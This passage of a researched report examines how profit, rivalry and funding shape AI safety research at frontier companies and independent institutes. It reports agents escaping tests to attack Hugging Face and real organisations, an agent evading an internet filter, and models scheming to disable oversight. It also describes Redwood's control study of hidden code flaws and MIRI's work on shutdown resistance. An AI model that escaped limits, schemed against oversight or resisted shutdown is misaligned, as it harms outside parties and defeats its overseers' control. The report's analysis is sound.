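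A count of company papers also can't show that companies are unusual. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the 9,439 papers in their sample, which covered generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025, as safety and reliability research. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, and searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses of AI.

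They found that 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with such uses, against 6 percent of the universities'. The gap is small. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers over five years instead of 67. The companies devoted a larger share of their output than the universities to safety and reliability as a whole, 16 percent against 12 percent. The individual topics are more revealing. The table shows the number of papers on each topic per 1,000 papers on generative AI, calculated from Strauss and colleagues' counts.

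| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 8 | 16 |

Companies studied accuracy about twice as often as universities did, and misinformation about a third as often. This is what one would expect if commercial value influenced the choice of topics, because paying customers dislike a chatbot that invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. But some of the numbers are small (the companies' figure for misinformation comes from eight papers), and universities studied persuasion and flattery no more often than companies did. Neither group had any papers on users becoming addicted to a chatbot or forming a relationship with one.

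Strauss and colleagues blame both profit and what they call "x-risk" ideology, the concern with human extinction that led many people into alignment research. Someone with that concern will choose alignment over misinformation for sincere reasons, and may think the companies' priorities are about right. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same skew but attributes it to the profit motive and quarterly earnings calls. Earnings calls may matter at Google, Meta and Microsoft, but they can't explain what OpenAI and Anthropic studied, since neither company had public shareholders in those years.

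The companies' choices matter more because other researchers build on their work. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Questions the companies don't study may therefore get little attention elsewhere.

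### The Superalignment team's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. No other frontier company had publicly promised such specific resources for safety.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders for some time (Fortune, 2025). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his best-known charge, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later, Fortune reported, citing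 unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for processors.

Commercial pressure can easily affect research through compute, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. After ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI could not use the processors it gave to the Superalignment team to serve paying subscribers. In November 2023, four months after promising the team compute, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not keep up with demand.

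The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because twenty percent of the compute secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount and OpenAI kept buying more. If its total doubled every year, the team's share would fall to 2.5 percent after three years, even if OpenAI kept its promise. The company published no schedule and asked no outsider to check, so the public learned of the shortfall only from people who were unhappy about it.

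Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The shortage of compute doesn't by itself prove that profit was the cause, because OpenAI also needed compute to train its next models, and a nonprofit racing Google would have faced the same choice. Internal politics may also have contributed. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, so the team's most senior defender had little influence after Altman returned. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each of these factors mattered.

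OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, which also sells products. This suggests that he objected to OpenAI's priorities rather than to working for a business.

### What staff may publish and say

Companies usually review their researchers' papers before publication, and they often have good reasons to hold something back. Delaney and colleagues mention that a paper on defending a model can teach attackers how to defeat the defence, and that many safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them helps competitors. When a paper doesn't appear, outsiders can't tell whether the company was protecting the public, protecting its business, or just avoiding embarrassment.

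Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and helped write its publication policies. When he left in October 2024, he said that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. He found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles.

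Google DeepMind seems to have moved in the same direction. Strauss and colleagues found that its published research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back papers for competitive reasons, partly by delaying strategically important ones on generative AI for six months. The fall may also reflect DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the maker of Google's Gemini products.

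OpenAI went much further with departing employees, asking them from at least 2019 to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He estimated that his shares would have made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

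Kokotajlo described the terms to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who published them in Vox in May 2024, within about a day of Leike's posts. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that he had signed and that gave the company similar powers. Within days OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their shares, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

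OpenAI's exit agreements show that a company that pays staff in its own shares can use those shares to keep them quiet after they leave. Altman's pay scheme of 2015 would have avoided this danger too. Anthropic also put bans on disparagement in some severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024, and said it was removing the bans and would not enforce them against anyone with a safety concern.

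Former staff still have ordinary confidentiality duties, and disputes about them continue. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees because they had handled sensitive information outside the company's procedures. The Wall Street Journal described them as alignment and safety researchers, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, responded that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he thought it crucial to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step, and OpenAI had not said. Most employers would have dismissed the three for leaking a model's design, but the case would look very different if they had passed on evidence of a danger.

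### Rules that a company can rewrite

A safety policy can protect researchers from commercial pressure by settling in advance what the company will do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, linked each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. A researcher who found that the safeguards weren't ready would not have to argue that a pause was worth the lost revenue, because the company had already promised to pause.

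Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports the company's argument that if it paused alone, less cautious competitors would dominate the industry and make everyone less safe. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That condition weakens the rule when it is most needed, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop when competitors are close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its competitors are close and whether they are less careful, although it has a commercial interest in both answers. Altman made a similar argument to Musk in 2015, that someone would build AGI anyway so it had better be them, and almost any company near the front can say the same.

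The argument may still be correct. If one careful laboratory stops for a year and three careless ones carry on, the world may end up with the same systems and fewer safeguards. Anthropic has also supported a remedy that would bind all laboratories at once. At the end of July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,000 people in the industry called on the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. Withdrawing the promise openly was also more honest than keeping one that the company expected to break.

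Even so, the change shows that a voluntary policy can guarantee little. Anthropic wrote the pledge, decided when it applied and then deleted it within two and a half years. Its reason was competition, which would also trouble a nonprofit trying to build the best models. But a company that depends on selling those models can lose customers and investors as well as influence when it falls behind.

### The pace of launches

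David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, an average of about one every three and a half months over his time there. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his main charge, that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks is needed.

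Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. A serious argument for the practice is that laboratory tests miss much of what happens when millions of people use a model, as Strauss and colleagues also argue. It may therefore be safer to release modest improvements and learn from small failures than to keep everything secret and release one enormous improvement. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*, Robinson objects that this method allows failures by design and that their consequences grow as the systems become more capable.

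Frequent launches make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each launch independently had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Twelve launches would then have about an 11 percent chance of causing at least one. A company that doubles its number of launches must roughly halve the risk of each to keep the total risk the same, and it has half as much time for each.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have overlapping safeguards so that one person's mistake does not cause a catastrophe (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He also wanted a new science that could show that much more capable systems will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them. OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training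 or holds models back when necessary.

Jacob Coxon's account is more about the race to build models than the schedule for releasing them. He spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

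He gave different reasons for the two companies' behaviour. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger to civilisation. He said that people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. If he is right, teaching OpenAI's staff about the risks would not be enough, because Anthropic's staff already know about them and race anyway.

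### When the companies slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always win. In August, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, then resumed it under tighter controls. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties. It had also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a second, wider pause covering its most capable models. At the end of that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

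Most of these decisions came after something went wrong outside the company. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Reports differ on what led to the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around a filter on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

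By then each company had commercial reasons to slow down. Few businesses will buy an agent that might attack a stranger's computers, and the victims can sue. The pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop when stopping also protects the business, and most companies would do the same after a public accident.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the better test. According to the reports, OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, although it had harmed nobody outside the company. Someone inside had to run those tests, report an unwelcome result and persuade the leadership to give up a planned launch, which is good evidence that internal testing can affect a commercial decision. But we don't know who made the decision or how much anyone resisted it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since one that exceeds its instructions is a poor product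 as well as a dangerous one. And the company was under intense scrutiny after the summer's attacks, so the same test result a year earlier might not have stopped the release.

The Superalignment team had a harder case to make because it wanted compute for a problem that did not exist yet, while the people who tested GPT-6.1 could point to something the model had done. Internal safety staff may therefore have real influence once they can demonstrate a failure, but much less when they ask for money or time to prevent one. Two cases are too few to prove this, but the pattern fits Robinson's objection to trial and error, which is what a company is practising if it slows down mainly after accidents. He resigned at about the time the shelved release became public, so OpenAI's willingness to stop that launch evidently did not reassure him.

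### Profit, rivalry and overconfidence

The clearest complaint about profit came from Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI in February 2026 when it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she compared the company's path to Facebook's. People have told the chatbot things they would tell few others, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI strong reasons to exploit this. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she doubted that such promises would last. The problem she described comes from the need for revenue, since an organisation without that need would have no reason to show advertisements.

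Anthropic's policy change and Coxon's account of the company are mainly about rivalry. Anthropic could make the same argument against pausing alone if it had no investors but still believed that OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory would build a dangerous system first. OpenAI's founders felt that kind of urgency in 2016, when they had nothing to sell.

Robinson blamed a third cause, the culture of Silicon Valley. In passages quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that AI now calls for humility, which does not come easily to people who owe their success to "extreme confidence". He thought OpenAI's approach to safety starts from optimism that it can solve problems as they arise. Engineers who have spent their careers releasing software and fixing it later may do the same with AI even without a share of the profits. A nonprofit that hired them would probably have the same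 habit.

These causes strengthen each other. A company that loses the race also loses customers, then investors, and then the compute it needs to catch up, so it has more to lose from falling behind than someone with no business to run. The market also rewards confident people. Someone who predicted disaster at every launch from 2022 to 2025 would have been wrong each time, as far as anyone can tell, while the people who ignored the warnings became rich.

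Each cause needs a different remedy. Hitzig's complaint supports the case for organisations that don't sell anything. Dealing with rivalry requires an agreement or a law that binds all the builders, whatever their legal form. Robinson proposes bringing in people and methods from industries that have already learned to handle dangerous machines. An independent institute that doesn't train frontier models avoids both the need for product revenue and the race to build, but its staff can still be overconfident.

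### What former employees cannot establish

Coxon's resignation post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what would happen as the pressure to race grew, because people under it "have to cut corners".

That is a reasonable prediction, but anyone could make it without having worked at Anthropic. Coxon was there for only four months and spent nearly all of them on pretraining. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he moved to safety research a week before he resigned. He is a good source on what his colleagues believed and how they talked about the race, but he was not well placed to know whether a safety team had lost an argument about a launch.

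Robinson was much better placed, but his criticism is still a judgement. He says that OpenAI did not take the care he thought necessary, and an equally experienced colleague might have a different standard. He may also know of failures that his duty of confidentiality prevents him from describing, so even people who have seen a great deal may make vague complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and readers can't tell from those words whether he meant money, competition or something else.

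Former employees who speak out are also unrepresentative. People who think their company is careful tend to stay, and those who leave quietly give no interviews. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and admitted that the company had no plan yet for controlling a system smarter than people. He and Coxon seem to have had similar fears, but he decided to stay, and a resignation doesn't show which of them was right. Silence is even harder to interpret for departures before May 2024, because OpenAI may have paid for it through its exit agreements.

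After Robinson's essay, some sceptical readers demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The request is fair because a person who is already rich risks little by resigning and may enjoy the attention. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. These sacrifices are good evidence that they meant what they said, but not that they were right about the companies. Someone who had sold all their shares could still make accusations that were true.

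Former employees cannot show what a different organisation would have done with the same model and the same competitors. To show that, researchers would need to compare launches across companies, using records of what safety staff recommended and what happened next, and almost all of those records are private. The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements did more than any other to change the company's conduct within days, and in that case Piper had the documents.

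## What independent institutes are for, and who pays for them

An independent institute has no product launches to delay or customers to lose, but it still needs funding. In AI safety, much of that funding comes from a handful of donors, three of whom invested in Anthropic. The case for independence therefore depends on whether researchers at these institutes do useful work that companies would not, and whether donors give them more freedom than investors would.

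### Why some researchers stay outside

Resolution, a nonprofit that began in 2026, works on aligning superintelligence. Its founders considered joining a frontier company, where they could have studied the best models more easily, but decided against it. "We might need to yell," they wrote. They hope to find methods that work, but if they find only obstacles, they want to be able to say so loudly. An employee with the same finding would first have to get it through the company's review, and Brundage found OpenAI's review too restrictive.

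The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers, argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that companies may play down catastrophic risks, or overestimate their ability to control those risks, to promote their products. They may also prefer remedies that improve their finances, such as regulation that keeps competitors out. The fund uses this argument to raise donations, so it isn't neutral. Company staff do sometimes speak out, as Hubinger did at Anthropic, but only as long as their employer tolerates it.

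Advocates also want a wider range of methods. Resolution's founders believe that safety research at the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They think that someone who joins a company to try something different will find it hard not to work on urgent problems in current models instead.

The history of AI control supports them. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control published between January 2022 and July 2024. In December 2023 Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published an early experimental study of control. Its researchers had a capable model, GPT-4, write programs and try to hide an exploitable flaw in them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, looked for suspicious code, and people could check only a few programs. The researchers compared ways of using GPT-3.5 and the limited human checks, and the best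 ones caught far more of the flaws than simple methods did. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have since worked on control too.

Some claims of neglect have less support. The fund lists interpretability on small models and robustness to attack among the subjects that companies largely ignore. Delaney and colleagues found company papers on interpretability and robustness, though not all of them fit the fund's narrower descriptions. The fund also lists alignment theory, which Resolution still considers neglected.

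Some of that theory has no obvious use in a product. Resolution wants to prove "asymptotic guarantees", which would show that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training time and data. The founders acknowledge that the proofs would rest on assumptions that real neural networks may not satisfy. A customer would be unlikely to pay for such a result, but researchers could use it to decide which training methods to trust before anyone builds a superintelligence.

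Finally, outsiders may be more credible. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, argues that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, and independent institutions to analyse that evidence. Companies sometimes want this credibility too. Few people would have believed OpenAI if it had cleared itself after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it brought in METR and Redwood to investigate.

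### OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project

On 19 February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI promised $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project. AISI created the fund to support alignment research by outsiders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that frontier laboratories are best placed to do research that needs their models and a lot of compute. But it says that the company also wanted to support approaches that "can be pursued outside of frontier labs", and that the laboratories have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. The fund's subjects include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

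OpenAI also presented the grant as a hedge. Progress towards AGI may depend on a breakthrough that changes the alignment problem, and today's main methods may stop working as systems grow. If every company relies on similar methods, those methods could all fail together, so it would help to have researchers whose ideas never depended on them. A company has little commercial reason to employ many people whose work matters most if its own plan is wrong.

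The statement supports the research claim, at least for work that doesn't need a frontier model. It doesn't mention outside checks on OpenAI's own models.

Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, had reported more than 800 applications to the fund from 42 countries. About 100 were very promising, but the fund was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to support them. OpenAI's grant was enough to fill 33 to 43 percent of that gap and made up about a fifth of the fund's eventual total of more than £27 million.

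OpenAI says it did not influence which projects were selected. This is believable because experts had already reviewed the proposals, so the grant mainly determined how far down the list the money would go. A more serious worry is that AISI also tests OpenAI's models. The grant pays other researchers, and a separate charity helps administer it, but an institute that hopes for a second grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor. There is no sign that this has affected AISI's tests.

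### The institutes and their results

Independent institutes differ in who pays for them and who decides what they work on.

| Institute | Main sources of money | Who sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Individual donors and foundations | Its own leaders |
| Future of Humanity Institute (closed in 2024) | Foundations and research grants | Its director, under Oxford's rules |
| METR | Foundations and individuals, with some public money | Its staff, within what companies let them test |
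| Apollo Research | Mostly philanthropic grants in its early years | Its staff, with the same limit |
| LawZero | Foundations and wealthy donors | Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues |
| AISI | The British government | Ministers set the mandate, and staff choose the research |
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving alone, to begin with | Research directors who report to Irving |

MIRI's work has moved from theory to advocacy. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, its researchers and a colleague at Oxford asked how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that values its task has a reason to resist, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Rewarding it for being switched off instead gives it a reason to provoke its designers into doing so. The researchers tested a proposal to make the AI indifferent to whether it is switched off, but showed that the proposal did not meet all their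 requirements, which left the problem unsolved. In 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book that a frontier company would be unlikely to fund, the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt to advanced AI development.

The Future of Humanity Institute's best-known product was also a book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk recommended to his followers the year before he helped to found OpenAI. The institute does not seem to have closed mainly for lack of money. In 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy promised it up to £13.4 million over three years, much of it on condition that the institute hired enough people. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute blamed "administrative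 headwinds", and the university gave little public explanation. Bostrom's apology in January 2023 for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s probably made the institute's position worse, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

A university gives researchers tenure and prestige but also has a say in whom they hire. Other university-linked centres have continued with outside money. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $2 million over two years for AI safety research at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

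Evaluators have produced results that companies had less reason to look for. METR's *Why donate?* lists a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took about 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. A company that sells coding tools would have had little to gain from running this trial. It had only 16 programmers, and the tools have improved a great deal since. Apollo Research, an evaluator in London, tested six leading models in 2024 by giving them goals that conflicted with their developers' wishes. Five of the six sometimes schemed, for example by trying to disable an oversight mechanism. Apollo had designed the situations to elicit scheming, so the results show what the models could do but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

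Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy) and Open Philanthropy. It first proposed a design for a "Scientist AI", which would estimate whether claims are true without having its own goals. Developers might use such a system to check whether an agent's next action is dangerous. Like MIRI in its early years, LawZero set out to build its own advanced AI. This puts it closer to the building claim than the other institutes now operating, though it has a tiny fraction of a frontier company's compute.

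AISI began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, though some newer systems took far longer. AISI doesn't depend on donors, but it answers to politicians. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute to stress crime and national security.

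Resolution is too new to have a comparable result. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, identifies Irving as Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist. Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026, describes Resolution's plan as a portfolio of neglected research bets. The founding team came from AISI and Timaeus, a small research group that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

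### What happened to Redwood's revenue

In 2026 a newsletter article called *Who Funds the Watchdogs* pointed out that Redwood's revenue had fallen from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Both figures are correct. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives these numbers from the institute's tax filings:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
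| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

Large grants explain much of the pattern. American charities normally record an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if the money has to last several years. Open Philanthropy made four grants to Redwood in 2021, worth $9.42 million in total. In August 2022 it promised another $10.7 million over 18 months, which would have paid for work until early 2024 but probably appeared in the accounts for 2022. It later made a grant of $5.3 million. These grants add up to $25.4 million, equal to 72 percent of the contributions Redwood reported from 2021 to 2023. The filings don't include donors' names, so matching the grants to those contributions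 is an inference, but the amounts and dates fit.

The grants don't show why nobody gave Redwood another large one in 2024, but it may not have needed one because it had become much smaller. Its spending fell by 77 percent in a year, and four of its technical staff had left during 2023. Redwood had also been running Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups. In 2023 three of Redwood's officers received part of their pay from a related organisation, which suggests that the office was becoming separate. By the end of 2024, Redwood had enough money to cover more than two years at its new rate of spending.

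The newsletter is therefore right that when an institute relies on a few large grants, its revenue can almost disappear for a year, but it makes Redwood's finances look worse than they were. It reports that Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. They fell that far in one year, but the amount Redwood owed also fell, by about two-thirds as much.

Redwood remains at least as dependent on its main donor as before. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that it now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The grant roughly equals Redwood's total revenue from 2021 to 2024.

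The two organisations also had people in common. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's board until November 2023, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on it until August 2024. METR now lists Cotra among its staff, along with Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist in 2024. These moves are unsurprising in such a small field, but they mean the two bodies that investigated OpenAI's agents were not entirely independent of each other.

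### A few donors, some with shares in Anthropic

Coefficient Giving advises Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once proposed for OpenAI's board, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna chairs it, and their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this one source has provided about $336 million for AI safety since 2017, between 30 and 40 percent of all tracked funding. The estimate is shaky, because the same article later gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes, and the couple have given away billions. It may also be out of date, since the grants to Redwood and Resolution alone come to $196 million.

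For now, Resolution depends entirely on Coefficient for funding. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much compute the institute needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, which is very fast for such a sum. That speed also means that a few people at one organisation could create one of the largest institutes in the field before any other funder had judged the plan.

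Researchers whom Coefficient Giving turns down have few other funders to ask. The newsletter quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small group that unsuccessfully asked Coefficient for $1 million, as saying the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." He was disappointed, and Coefficient may have had good reasons to refuse. But Coefficient is also trying to decide which new institutes should exist through *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects.

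Even Coefficient's approval may not be enough to get funding from Good Ventures. Forethought, a research group that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, told potential donors that Coefficient had evaluated and endorsed it. Coefficient was recommending it to other donors, but Good Ventures was not funding it. Funding can also disappear suddenly. According to the newsletter, AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

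Three of the main donors, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's stake was worth about $500 million in November 2025. Earlier that year they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, so that any large return would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. They have no stake in OpenAI, although their foundation gave it $30 million in 2017.

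Moving the shares means that Moskovitz and Tuna can't get richer from them, but the amount they can give to institutes that criticise Anthropic still rises with the company's value. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, so the stake has probably grown several times over if they have kept it.

Coefficient has since adopted a stricter rule for new investments. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient will normally give any shares it receives in AI and biosecurity companies straight to that foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". The rule also prevents the shares from paying for AI safety work. But it covers only future shares that Coefficient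 receives, and Moskovitz bought his Anthropic stake himself.

SaferAI rates companies' safety practices. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. The ratings may be fair, and Anthropic may deserve to come first. A reader who doubts this can check the published method but can't rule out that SaferAI would have been harsher with a different funder.

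The stock market listings could make these ties much stronger. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Only some of that money would go to AI safety. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. The AI publication Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, calculated in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion at the February valuation. At a $2 trillion valuation, it would be worth about $200 billion if they still owned the same share of the company. Anthropic has also pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO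 Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

All this weakens the claim that donors are neutral, but their incentives still differ from those of a company's investors. An investor in OpenAI loses money if a safety finding delays a product, while most donors lose nothing and many fund the work because they want such findings. The risk of bias is greatest when a donor holds shares in the company that an institute judges. It is smaller when the donor only has strong opinions, though those opinions still determine which research gets done.

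### Rules on company money

Institutes have drawn the line in different places.

- METR has never taken money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies. It does accept free use of their models.
- The Alignment Project accepts money from companies but doesn't let them choose the projects.
- Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from AI companies such as Google and from government agencies, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

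METR's rule used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual laboratory employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The new rule came at a good time, since the listing has made many Anthropic employees rich. But it doesn't cover shareholders, and METR names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, among its supporters. METR also uses pooled funds, in which an intermediary combines many people's gifts, so a frontier company's employee could in principle give to METR indirectly unless the intermediary checks. METR also benefits from free use of companies' models, and would have to pay for its testing if a company stopped offering this.

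Epoch's experience shows why disclosure matters. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch made to test AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but readers of the score deserved to know about it.

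Limiting any one donor's share of an institute's funding would deal with dependence more directly. GiveWell (2017), which recommends charities and helped to start Open Philanthropy, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20 percent of its operating costs. Few AI safety institutes could follow this rule now. To keep Coefficient's $108 million under such a cap, Resolution would need to raise $432 million from other sources.

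Institutes that try to diversify their funding often find the same donors. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research institute FAR.AI lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. The money from all three traces back to people who invested in Anthropic in 2021. Having several funders is still much better than having one, because an institute can survive a quarrel with any one of them.

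### Pay, hiring and adoption

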